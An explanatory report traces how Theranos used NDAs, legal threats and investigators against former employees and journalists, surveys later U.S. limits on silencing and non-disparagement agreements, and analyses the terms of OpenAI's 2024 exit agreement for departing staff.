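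In September the company began appealing to people above Carreyrou. Prosecutors alleged that on September 8 Boies wrote to the editor-in-chief of Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher, to try to stop the story. A month later, he and Heather King, the general counsel of Theranos, spoke to the editor and others. Holmes also wrote on September 8 to Rupert Murdoch, the executive chairman of News Corp, which owns Dow Jones. Murdoch had invested more than $100 million in Theranos. She told him that in his place she would want to be "in the loop", and that she hoped an editor would meet her team. Murdoch declined to intervene. The Journal published its first article about a week after Boies and King spoke to the editor.

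Theranos considered legal action against the Wall Street Journal, which Holmes and Boies discussed in some of their emails, according to Daily Journal's *Theranos chief’s emails with David Boies admitted for fraud trial* (2021). Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Emails With Boies Are Fair Game for Trial* (2021) reports that the emails were about her work with Boies to try to stop the newspaper's exposé. Holmes fought to keep them from the jury, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them.

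The most likely reason Theranos did not sue is that a lawsuit would have exposed its technology to scrutiny in court. To win a defamation case against a newspaper over a matter of public concern, Theranos would have had to show that the articles were false. The Journal's lawyers could have demanded laboratory records and questioned staff under oath. Suing Shultz or Cheung for breach of an NDA would have been safer, because truth is not a defence to that claim. But the company would still have had to tell a judge which secrets they had disclosed, including failed quality checks.

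### Holmes's explanation and Boies's defence

Holmes maintained that she had been protecting trade secrets. Before her trial, her lawyers argued that the NDAs, locked laboratories and legal letters were mostly ordinary steps of the kind California law requires of any company that wants to keep its trade secrets. Judge Davila accepted that the two sides could dispute this in front of the jury, but he refused to exclude the evidence because he thought it was directly relevant to the alleged fraud and to what Holmes had done to keep it going. He also warned prosecutors that they could not blame her for Boies's actions just because she ran the company and had influence over him. They would have to connect her to each act. Holmes provided part of that connection when she testified that the handling of the Journal was "a disaster" and "we totally messed it up".

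Shultz answered the argument about trade secrets by saying, "Fraud is not a trade secret." This oversimplifies the law, which can protect "negative information", but it is a good answer to Theranos's actual demands that he deny having talked and inform on others.

Boies has defended himself by citing his professional duties. He told the New York Times in 2018 that lawyers can choose their clients but not how to represent them. Once they take a case, he said, they are "duty- and honor-bound" to fight for the client effectively and aggressively within the bounds of the system, and cannot abandon a client under fire except in extraordinary circumstances.

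This argument has some merit. A lawyer whose client reports a theft of secrets usually cannot check the chemistry. Warning letters and private investigators are lawful, and honest clients need them too. Boies has represented women who accused the financier Jeffrey Epstein of abuse, and few people would object if his firm hired investigators to trace an abuser's money. If lawyers had to be certain of their clients' honesty before sending a warning letter, many people with good claims would go without one.

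Boies's critics reply that the duty to defend a client does not extend to frightening witnesses. Shultz says he met many good lawyers during his ordeal, but that others, in trying to win, "forget what it actually means to be a good lawyer". Boies was also much closer to Theranos than outside lawyers normally are to their clients. Holmes wrote in a letter to shareholders that he had attended board meetings for several years and had formally joined the board in July 2015 (*For our shareholders*, a trial exhibit in the emails of Mattis and Holmes, 2015), so he was a director when he wrote to Dow Jones. His firm also had a financial interest in Theranos. The Journal reported that Theranos had paid the firm for the Fuisz case with more than 300,000 shares, then valued at $4.5 million.

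The dispute is largely about what Boies knew. Prosecutors never charged him, and his seat on the board does not prove that he knew the tests were failing. But a director is supposed to oversee management, and two former laboratory workers had independently described the same faults. He was in a better position than almost anyone to have their claims checked before threatening to sue over them. The affidavit is even harder to defend on his own principle. If his firm's lawyers pressed Shultz to swear that he was not a source while believing that he was, they were asking for a statement they thought was false, which no duty to a client requires.

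### What the threats achieved

The threats drove away some of Carreyrou's sources, at least for a time. According to *Bad Blood*, Shultz broke off contact with him after the confrontation, and the doctors who signed statements were no longer much use as sources. It is hard to say how long this delayed publication, because a careful newspaper would have spent months checking such claims anyway. Theranos said it had run almost four million tests in the year and a half before November 2015, which is more than 200,000 a month. Only a minority of the results came from the company's own device, but each month of delay meant more patients who could not know whether theirs did.

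Eighteen months passed between Shultz's email to Holmes and the first article. The letters and investigators can explain only the last few months of that time. For the first year, NDAs and the company's reputation for suing may have been enough to keep the sources from going to the press.

Theranos also kept its influence over the directors who might have questioned Holmes. Two weeks after the Journal's first article, she sent them the shareholder letter and a set of documents rebutting the newspaper. Jim Mattis, a retired Marine general on the board, replied that it was "a strong package" with much data to counter the articles. He was hearing the case for the technology from Holmes, while former employees who could have told him what was wrong with it risked a lawsuit if they tried.

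The Shultz family suffered too. For more than a year Tyler and his grandfather, George Shultz, communicated mainly through lawyers. Tyler missed George's 95th birthday party, which Holmes attended. Cheung recalled that Tyler's father, caught between his own father and his son, supported Tyler but badly wanted the legal battles to end. She said the two men started having dinner together again only some years later, once the grandfather had accepted the truth.

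### Why the threats failed

Shultz was able to resist partly because his parents could find $400,000 for lawyers and had a house to sell if that ran out. Most people in their first job don't have that kind of support. Money does not explain why Cheung went to both a reporter and a federal agency while expecting a lawsuit. She described talking to Carreyrou as her "final resort" for getting out the truth about what was happening to patients' samples.

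Carreyrou did not rely on any one former employee's word. He told NPR that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that having Shultz and Cheung as corroborating sources was "absolutely critical", according to Dark Daily. A newspaper would be reckless to print one former employee's word against a company worth $9 billion, which could dismiss the source as bitter or confused. It is much harder to dismiss a laboratory director, a research engineer and a lab associate who describe the same failures. Theranos wanted names from Shultz because it could not discredit all the sources until it knew who they were. By refusing, he protected the others as well as himself.

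The Journal had signed no NDA and could pay its lawyers more easily than Shultz's parents could. It was vulnerable through its owner, Rupert Murdoch, a Theranos investor who stood to lose more than $100 million if the story was true and the paper printed it. The story survived this stage because Murdoch did not intervene. Other owners might at least have asked the editor to wait, and the law would not have stopped them.

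Theranos had even less power over CMS. A laboratory that tests patients must follow federal rules and admit inspectors, whatever its employees have signed. Holmes's lawyers pointed out before her trial that a state agency would usually have surveyed the company's laboratory in Newark, California. CMS did it instead, and sent staff from its central office, because of media attention and complaints. Holmes had steered inspectors away from the company's own devices in 2013, but by the autumn of 2015 regulators had heard from someone who had worked with them. Inspectors first visited in September, several weeks before the Journal published anything, and returned in November.

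## What changed after Theranos was exposed?

The inspectors who visited Theranos's Newark laboratory in autumn 2015 found problems that ended the company's testing business. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the problems put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, fined Theranos and banned Holmes from owning or running a clinical laboratory for two years. By then Theranos had voided two years of results from its own device. It closed its laboratories and blood-collection centres that October and dissolved in 2018.

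The SEC brought its fraud case in March 2018. According to the SEC, Holmes and Balwani had claimed that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue from operations was little more than $100,000. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges. She agreed to pay $500,000, return 18.9 million shares, give up voting control and stay out of the management of any public company for ten years. Theranos was private, so the ban would not have stopped her from running another company like it.

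Criminal charges followed that June. Fox News' *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes charged with fraud by SEC* reports that they came out of a two-and-a-half-year federal investigation that the Journal's articles had prompted. Prosecutors accused Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors, doctors and patients. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, all concerning investors, and acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients.

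Balwani is serving a sentence of nearly 13 years, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear his appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes entered prison in May 2023 and is serving 11 years and three months. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported in January that she had asked the administration to shorten her sentence. She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 and to be released on 22 February 2030, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

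### No penalty for the threats

None of these penalties was for intimidating former employees such as Shultz and Cheung. The SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani with deceiving investors, and the criminal counts concerned investors and patients. Prosecutors used the letters and private investigators as evidence that Holmes knew about the fraud and wanted to keep it going. At her sentencing, Tyler Shultz's father told the judge that his son had slept with a knife under his pillow. No court is known to have penalised the lawyers or investigators involved.

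Most of what Theranos did to silence people was legal, or at least hard to prosecute. The federal witness-tampering law forbids using threats to keep someone from testifying or from telling federal investigators about a crime, but Theranos's lawyers were trying to stop people from talking to a newspaper. The affidavit they wanted from Shultz might have raised harder legal questions if he had signed it, but he refused.

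Shultz's parents also had no obvious way to get their $400,000 back. California law lets defendants recover legal fees when they get a judge to throw out a lawsuit that punishes them for speaking on public issues, but Theranos never filed a suit. A company that only threatens to sue can therefore impose much of the cost of a lawsuit without the risk of having to pay the other side's legal fees.

Shultz and Cheung later founded Ethics in Entrepreneurship, a non-profit that tries to teach start-up founders, employees and investors to deal with ethical problems early. Shultz also started a diagnostics company, Flux Biosciences.

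### Reports to the SEC

The strongest federal limit on silencing agreements was already in force when Theranos sued the Fuisz family. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis and the SEC's failure to act on repeated tips about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The Act rewards people who give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC (2011) wrote the detailed rules, which took effect on 12 August 2011.

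The last of them, Rule 21F-17, deals with employers who try to keep such information from reaching the agency. Under the rule, listed in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" over such communications. The rule makes an exception for some information that comes from the legal representation of a client.

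The rule is very broad in one respect, because "no person" is not limited to employers or public companies. Bishop points out in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it could seemingly apply to anyone. He wrote this after the SEC had settled with a broker-dealer and two investment advisers for impeding their own clients.

The SEC took almost four years to use the rule against a restrictive agreement. On 1 April 2015 it fined KBR, an engineering company in Houston, $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) said it knew of no case in which KBR had actually prevented someone from contacting it, but it objected to the blanket ban because people might keep quiet out of fear of the consequences.

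It is hard to prove that an agreement kept someone silent, because an agency can seldom find the people who decided not to call it, and those people have little reason to come forward years later. After its action against KBR, the SEC could build a case on the wording of a document. KBR paid the fine to settle, without admitting the charges, and added language telling employees that they could report violations to federal agencies without its permission.

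Companies also had to leave whistleblowers' financial awards intact. The SEC (2023) fined Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, $225,000 for having some departing employees waive their right to these awards. The employees could still take part in government investigations, but the waiver removed much of their incentive to do so. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, 22 former employees had signed, and Monolith was the first private company to face such a charge other than brokers and investment advisers. The firm represents whistleblowers and has an interest in stressing the rule's reach, but the SEC itself used the case to warn "both private and public companies".

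Later that month the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million. The firm had required about 400 departing employees, as a condition of receiving their deferred compensation, to state that they had made no complaint to any government agency. By the end of 2023 the SEC had punished both a private company outside finance and a firm that used deferred pay as leverage over departing employees.

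Enforcement increased after that. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, counts a record 11 actions under the rule in the fiscal year ending in September 2024. Under its next chair, Paul Atkins, the SEC did not bring its first action until May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). Like Monolith, Foot Locker had made departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards. About 148 people signed such agreements to receive severance pay, and the penalty was $148,000, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

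That is roughly $1,000 per agreement. Monolith paid about ten times as much for each, but $225,000 is still a small sum for a company determined to hide something. The rule probably works better on companies that want to avoid trouble with the SEC, because removing a few lines from a template costs them almost nothing.

The rule protects little beyond reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. It does not cover an interview with a newspaper. The SEC enforces the rule, so a former employee who receives a threatening letter depends on the agency to act. Dodd-Frank also forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. It does not help an employee who is fired for complaining only to a manager, which is where Shultz and Cheung first took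 their concerns.

Rule 21F-17 applied to Theranos throughout 2015. The company was private, but it sold shares to investors, and lying to them was a securities violation. However, the known threats concerned contact with the Journal, and Cheung's report went to CMS. The SEC could perhaps have argued, as it did against KBR, that the company's NDAs discouraged people from reporting to the agency, depending on whether the NDAs had an exception for such reports. The SEC instead charged the fraud, which was far more serious and easier to explain.

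### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

Theranos accused both Shultz and Cheung of revealing trade secrets. In April 2016, six months after the first Journal article, Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which would have given them a partial defense. The act allows companies to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, but it also gives whistleblowers immunity in some circumstances.

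The Act protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects them when they include trade secrets in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers employees, contractors and consultants at both public and private companies.

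Employers must mention the immunity in any new contract that governs trade secrets or confidential information, or refer to a policy document that explains it. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the Act. This sanction is mild because it only matters once a company has sued and won. An employee who has never heard of the immunity may be too frightened to speak at all.

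The immunity would have been most useful to Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director who deleted his copies of work emails under pressure from Theranos's lawyers. He could have given the emails to his own lawyer in confidence to prepare a report to CMS, though he might still have had to defend this in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the new immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because the employee had not yet shown what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

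The Act also does not protect a source who talks to a journalist. It does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a company can try to enforce an NDA. Courts may refuse to enforce a contract that would hide a crime from the authorities, but an employee would have to rely on a judge's view of public policy rather than the text of the statute.

Despite the timing, the immunity does not seem to be a response to Theranos. The Act was mainly meant to help companies, many of which had lobbied for years for a way to sue in federal court. The immunity drew on work by the law professor Peter Menell, who argued that fear of trade secret suits kept people from reporting illegal conduct, including fraud against the government. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had long been interested in protecting whistleblowers, added it to the bill.

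### The campaign against harassment

Two of the laws that most directly limit non-disparagement clauses came from the movement against sexual harassment. In October 2017, newspapers and magazines began reporting that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had for decades used settlements and NDAs to silence women. Many other people then said they had signed similar agreements, and legislators in several states responded.

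California first restricted settlements that hid the facts of sexual harassment and sex discrimination. In 2020, two former Pinterest employees, Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, exposed a gap in that law when they publicly accused the company of discriminating against them both as women and as Black people. The law gave them some protection when they talked about sex discrimination but none when they talked about race. Ozoma then campaigned for a wider law, SB 331, which took effect on 1 January 2022.

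SB 331 covers every kind of harassment and discrimination that California prohibits, and it also bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". A non-disparagement clause in such an agreement must say that the employee can still discuss harassment, discrimination or "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". The employer must also tell the employee that they can consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. Similar limits apply to agreements that a person must sign to get or keep a job.

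Unlike Rule 21F-17, SB 331 covers disclosures to anyone, including reporters, friends and the public. If it had been in force in 2014, it might well have helped Shultz and Cheung, who worked in California and had reason to think the laboratory was breaking federal rules. Theranos could have argued that the phrase "in the workplace" refers to how a company treats its staff, not how it handles patients' blood. The phrase "any other conduct" makes that reading hard to accept, but someone would have had to be the first to test it. The law also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

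Congress passed a narrower law, the Speak Out Act, in November 2022. A leading advocate of the Act was Gretchen Carlson, a former Fox News presenter who had sued the network's chairman for sexual harassment in 2016. The Act prevents courts from enforcing an NDA or a non-disparagement clause in a dispute over sexual harassment or assault, if the person signed before the dispute arose. It applies to private companies nationwide. But it does not affect settlements signed after a complaint, and it does not cover other kinds of wrongdoing. An employee who promised on her first day never to criticise the company could accuse her manager of assault, but the promise would still bar her from saying that the product was unsafe.

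### The labour board and severance agreements

The broadest limit on severance agreements came from a dispute at a hospital in Michigan. As the appeals court recounts in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, early in the pandemic the hospital sent home 11 workers who greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre, because it considered their job nonessential. In June 2020 it laid them off without involving their union in the decision, and offered them severance agreements directly, with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

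The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the federal law on unions and collective action, ruled on the McLaren case in February 2023. It held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement with overly broad clauses. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), it makes no difference whether the employee signs or the employer tries to enforce the terms. McLaren's non-disparagement clause began "At all times hereafter", so it had no end date.

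The board based its reasoning on employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, which they have even without a union. Workers exercise that right partly by talking to colleagues, former colleagues and the public. An agreement that forbids any harmful remark about an employer takes the right away, and the board thought that offering money for silence pressured people to give it up.

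Business groups had some reason to complain. The decision overturned two 2020 rulings, *Baylor* and *IGT*, under which such an offer was generally lawful on its own. Marvin Kaplan, the board's only Republican at the time, called them "sound, pragmatic decisions", according to HR Dive. Employers who had followed those rulings in good faith now had to rewrite their agreements, and it was unclear how narrow a clause had to be. The reversal also had as much to do with politics as with the hospital, because presidents appoint the board's members and its view of the law often changes when the majority does.

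In September 2024 the appeals court upheld the result against the hospital without deciding whether the new standard was right. Fredrikson, another law firm, concluded that the standard therefore remained binding on the board's own cases. It has since come under pressure from the board's new leadership:

- In February 2025 the acting general counsel withdrew his predecessor's guidance on the decision, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026). This suggested that such clauses were no longer a priority, but it did not change the law.
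- In April 2026 the board applied the standard again, because it lacked the three votes that it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent (Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026)). One of its judges followed suit in May.
- In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which produced a 3–1 majority, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) noted. Within three weeks the general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case called *Valley Radiology*, according to Benesch (2026).

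The first precedent the new majority reversed was on a different issue, the discipline of workers who lose their temper on picket lines, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. *McLaren Macomb* appears to still be in force in December 2026, but an employee deciding whether to sign an agreement can't count on it lasting.

Even at its strongest, the decision does not protect supervisors, who have no rights under this part of the law. That excludes many of the people who know most about a company's problems. Rosendorff, who ran a laboratory, would almost certainly have counted as a supervisor. The board can order a company to withdraw a clause and tell its workers it has done so, but it cannot fine the company.

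### Did Theranos lead to reform?

The origins of these laws suggest that they were not responses to Theranos. Rule 21F-17 came four years before the scandal. Companies that wanted to protect their secrets lobbied for the Defend Trade Secrets Act. SB 331 and the Speak Out Act were responses to harassment and discrimination, and *McLaren Macomb* arose from a layoff. Theranos was often cited in a different policy debate, about how closely the government should regulate tests that a laboratory designs for its own use.

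Theranos may have had an indirect influence. The SEC called the case "an important lesson for Silicon Valley" and stressed that private companies are not exempt from the laws against fraud. Its later action against Monolith is consistent with that, but the SEC did not link the two. It was also bringing more of these cases every year, so it might have acted against a private company anyway.

David Boies represented both Theranos and Harvey Weinstein. In November 2017 the New Yorker reported that Boies had signed a contract with Black Cube, a private intelligence company that was investigating Weinstein's accusers and the journalists working on the story. Boies later said his firm should not have hired investigators it did not select and direct. Former Theranos employees had faced similar methods two years earlier, but only the Weinstein case led to a wave of laws about secrecy.

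A likely explanation is that thousands of people recognised their own experience in the accounts of Weinstein's victims, and legislators heard from many of them. Few people had worked in a laboratory like Theranos's. The Theranos case also seemed resolved once the company had closed and its leaders were in prison, so the methods that had nearly kept the fraud hidden attracted less attention than the fraud itself.

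### Dangerous but lawful

In May 2024 nearly all of these protections depended on someone having broken the law. They would have been enough for the employees of Theranos, who had fraud to report and a federal agency with the power to inspect the laboratory, but they help much less when a company is doing something dangerous but legal.

Suppose an engineer leaves a private company because she thinks it is about to release a product without enough testing. No regulation sets a minimum amount of testing, and the company has told its investors about the risk, so she has no securities violation to report to the SEC. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not protect her if she shows the test results to an official, because she does not suspect a violation of the law. SB 331 lets her talk about unlawful acts, but releasing the product is not unlawful. If she was not a supervisor, *McLaren Macomb* might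 protect her if she complains that her team was overworked, but not if she warns of the danger to the public, because that is not one of her working conditions.

A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement clause takes a legal risk by telling anyone what worries her. Researchers leaving AI companies in the spring of 2024 could easily be in this position, since no federal statute set safety standards for the models they had helped to build.

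## What did OpenAI's exit agreement demand?

When employees resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent them a termination letter and a contract called a General Release, copies of which leaked to the press in May 2024. The letter gave them 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity they had already earned. Besides giving up legal claims, anyone who signed the General Release promised to keep its terms secret and not to disparage OpenAI, and agreed that the company could take the equity back if they broke either promise. Someone who thought OpenAI was doing something dangerous but lawful would have had to choose between saying so in public and keeping most of several years' pay.

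### Units in a holding company

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units (PPUs). *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes these as essentially rights to the company's future profits. Employees held units in Aestas Management Company, not shares in OpenAI itself. Aestas Management Company held matching units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. An OpenAI entity managed both companies.

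OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the rules for the units. By default, a quarter of the grant vested on its first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Someone who left after exactly two years had therefore earned half the grant and lost the other half, a common arrangement at technology companies. The 2024 dispute was about units that people had already earned.

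Even vested units might produce no cash for years. OpenAI warned members on the first page of the Aestas agreement that the company might never make a profit and was free to put all its cash flow back into research. Members could not transfer their units without consent, and OpenAI warns on its website that any transfer without its written consent is void. In practice, people who wanted money had to wait for a tender event. There had been three by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The first was in mid-2021, the second in spring 2023, and the third from November 2023 to March 2024.

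### From the grant to the letter

When employees received their units, they accepted a requirement to sign a release later. The termination letter cites Section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements as the source of that requirement. A new hire had little reason to object, because releases are routine and someone starting a job has no claims against the employer yet.

Under the fuller version of the rule in the Aestas agreement, a departing member had 60 days to sign and deliver "a general release of claims against the Company and the other Members". If they did not, they lost all their units. The cancellation took effect from the day they left, so they also had to repay any profits they had received since then.

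The General Release covers a person's whole employment at OpenAI and adds promises that last for the rest of their life. A careful reader of that passage might have expected to give up only claims about the equity itself, such as a dispute over unpaid profits, because "the Company" there is Aestas, LLC, and the release was to deal with "all matters relating to the Company".

The Aestas agreement required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which, read literally, allowed OpenAI to add almost any terms it liked. A former employee could argue that this clause covered only a release of claims, and that a promise not to criticise someone in future doesn't release any claims. The Aestas agreement also barred OpenAI from using the release to reduce a member's rights over anything that happened after they left. The General Release arguably did this to people who signed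 after their last day, because it waived claims over conduct up to the date of the release.

The termination letter confirmed the resignation, explained when pay and health insurance would end, and told anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". OpenAI would provide the release separately. The letter did not mention the extra promises, so an employee who had read only the letter could reasonably have resigned without knowing that the company would ask them to stay silent.

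### What each side gave

Under clause 1 of the General Release, the employee keeps their vested units in return for signing. The clause offers no severance pay or anything else, and in clause 2 the employee accepts the units as "the entire amount of monetary consideration".

Units that had already vested look like poor consideration for the exit agreement. OpenAI's best answer would have been that employees never owned the units unconditionally, because the grant had always required a release. That argument is reasonable for a plain waiver of claims, but weaker for secrecy and non-disparagement, which the Aestas provision on releases does not mention.

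In clause 6, the employee gives up claims against OpenAI and a long list of people connected to it, including its officers, employees, lawyers and equity holders. The waiver covers claims of discrimination, defamation, fraud and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)". Waiving a whistleblowing claim gives up the right to sue, but not the right to report. Suppose a researcher warned her managers about a security failure and they took her off her project a month later. After signing, she could still report the failure to an agency, but she could not sue OpenAI for punishing her unless the law prohibited waiving that claim.

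Clause 7 extends the waiver to claims she does not know she has. California law normally excludes these from a general release if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. But employers can ask people to give up that protection, and OpenAI did. If the researcher learned a year later that a manager had removed her because of her warning, it would probably be too late to sue. OpenAI did not release any claims against her in return.

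Clause 5, the main carve-out, allows an employee to file charges with any state or federal agency, give information and take part in investigations. It overrides the rest of the contract, including the secrecy and non-disparagement clauses, so the release does not forbid a report to the SEC. It does not mention Congress, foreign regulators or the press.

The employee also waives any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency or anyone else pursues one of these claims on their behalf. Clause 20 has a similar waiver, limited to recovery from OpenAI. OpenAI's wording is more ambiguous than the waiver of whistleblower awards for which the SEC had fined Monolith. A lawyer might conclude that it did not cover such awards, because the SEC pays them itself and does not sue on a whistleblower's behalf. But an employee without a lawyer could easily conclude that they would get nothing for reporting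 a violation.

### What had to stay secret

Under clause 10, the employee must "now and forever" keep the terms of the agreement and the settlement amount confidential. She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but not a brother, a close friend or her next employer. She is also liable if anyone she is allowed to tell repeats the information, so she breaches the contract if her father tells a neighbour that she had to promise not to criticise OpenAI.

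The agreement makes exceptions for disclosures that the law requires, employees' legal right to act together over working conditions, and information about sexual harassment or abuse. None of these exceptions would let a former employee tell a journalist why she had declined an interview.

Piper (2024), the journalist who first reported on the agreement, wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even acknowledging that the NDA existed would violate it. Her summary was right for most purposes, though the text of clause 10 is a little narrower. It makes only the terms and the amount confidential, so a former employee could perhaps have said, "I signed a release when I left." But if someone asked why she never discussed the company, she could not answer "because I agreed not to criticise it" without disclosing a term.

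Clause 12 covers information "of a confidential or secret nature" that people learned at work. Its examples of what OpenAI considers proprietary include trade secrets, computer programs and data, as well as policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". Former employees must not disclose any of this, "or anything relating to it", without the chief operating officer's written consent, and the duty has no end date.

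An AI company has good reasons to keep some of these things secret, because its training methods are valuable to competitors and details of its security could help someone steal its models. But clause 12 also covers how the company runs itself, which is the subject of most informed criticism. A former employee who says the safety team was understaffed is talking about staffing. If she says the company launches products first and tests them later, she may be revealing a practice or even a philosophy.

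The General Release contains no mention of the whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. But OpenAI attached the confidentiality agreement the employee had signed on joining, which may have included the required notice of that immunity.

Clause 13 requires departing employees to hand over all documents and data about OpenAI. They would have to rely on memory or on other people to support anything they said later, as Adam Rosendorff did after he deleted his emails.

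### The ban on criticism

The non-disparagement promise, in the second sentence of clause 14, bars the employee from communicating "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to third parties about OpenAI or the people and companies connected to it. It applies to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

Press summaries usually left out that qualifier and so overstated the scope of clause 14. Piper wrote that the agreement forbade people "for the rest of their lives" from criticising their former employer, and Gizmodo reported that "speaking negatively about OpenAI" could put someone's equity at risk. The summaries were right about the duration, because the clause has no end date.

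How much they overstated it depends on what "reasonably calculated" means. In ordinary English, a statement calculated to harm a company is one intended to harm it. On that reading, a former researcher could publish a paper on a flaw in ChatGPT, or tell a friend that her old manager was disorganised, as long as she was not trying to damage OpenAI. But lawyers often use the phrase for something likely to have a certain effect, whatever the speaker intended. A newspaper interview about careless safety testing would probably harm OpenAI's reputation even if the speaker only wanted the testing to improve. A former employee could not know in advance which reading an arbitrator would choose.

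The clause makes no exception for true statements. OpenAI's list includes "disparaging" and "derogatory" as well as two words for defamation, so a court could apply the same reasoning that the Georgia court used against Wayne Camp's former employees.

The rest of clause 14 gives employees some protection. They may comply with the law and with valid orders from a court or government agency, though they must promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department of any such order. They also keep their "protected rights", including the right to act together with other employees, "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement". Few people without legal training would know which rights those are. Clause 14 does not include the plainer sentence about unlawful conduct that California's SB 331 requires.

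The first sentence of the clause attracted less attention, but in some situations it is broader. It commits the employee "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with current or prospective employees, suppliers, investors and several other groups, whether or not this harms OpenAI's reputation. Suppose a graduate student with a job offer from OpenAI asks a former employee whether to accept it, and the former employee says she wouldn't, because the company ignores its safety researchers. The conversation may do little harm to OpenAI's reputation, since hardly anyone else will hear of it, but it could still count as interference with a prospective employee.

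The agreement was closer to a lifelong ban on damaging criticism than to a total ban, but it still covered most of what a worried former employee would want to tell a newspaper.

### What a breach could cost

Under clause 11, an employee who breaks the promises about secrecy or disparagement is liable for all damages OpenAI suffers. OpenAI can also seek an order to stop them from speaking. If it proves a breach, it can recover its legal fees and whatever the employee received under the agreement, including equity.

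The employee's equity was therefore at risk even after they had signed. The penalty also did not depend on the harm. A former OpenAI employee could lose millions of dollars over one interview, even if the company could not show that it had lost any customers. That is far more than the Massachusetts awards that Mintz's lawyers knew of. It is less clear what would happen to someone who had already sold their units. OpenAI could argue that they owed it the proceeds, but clause 11 does not mention proceeds.

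Clause 11 also refers to "non-competition" obligations in the agreement, although no clause forbids working for a competitor. Clauses 4 and 8 are blank. OpenAI may have adapted an older template without checking it closely. That might explain some of the odd wording, but an employee still had to treat every clause as binding.

Clause 20 sends disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration company, in San Francisco. Each side pays half the cost of the arbitration, and the arbitrator must award legal fees to the winner unless the law forbids it. Clause 21 separately entitles the winner to its costs. Either side can still ask a court for an emergency order.

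The risk of public scrutiny probably kept Theranos from suing Shultz and Cheung. Arbitration would have removed that risk for OpenAI, which could have pursued a critic in a private hearing under a contract whose terms the critic had to keep secret.

If someone in human resources had told a departing employee that OpenAI never enforced clause 11, that assurance would have had little legal weight. In clause 16, the employee states that they have not relied on anything outside the written agreement, and clause 19 allows changes only in writing with both parties' signatures.

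### Seven days to sign

Under clause 24, the General Release is "null and void" if the employee does not sign it within seven days. This is hard to reconcile with the 60 days in the termination letter. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline had not yet lost their units, but their release was void. They needed OpenAI to send another, because one they wrote themselves might not be "acceptable to the Company".

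OpenAI used the shorter deadline to pressure departing employees. Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, the company said that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that it was "just doing things by the book".

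The one-week deadline usually met SB 331's minimum of five business days. But the General Release also waives age discrimination claims, and for those, federal law required giving workers aged 40 and over 21 days.

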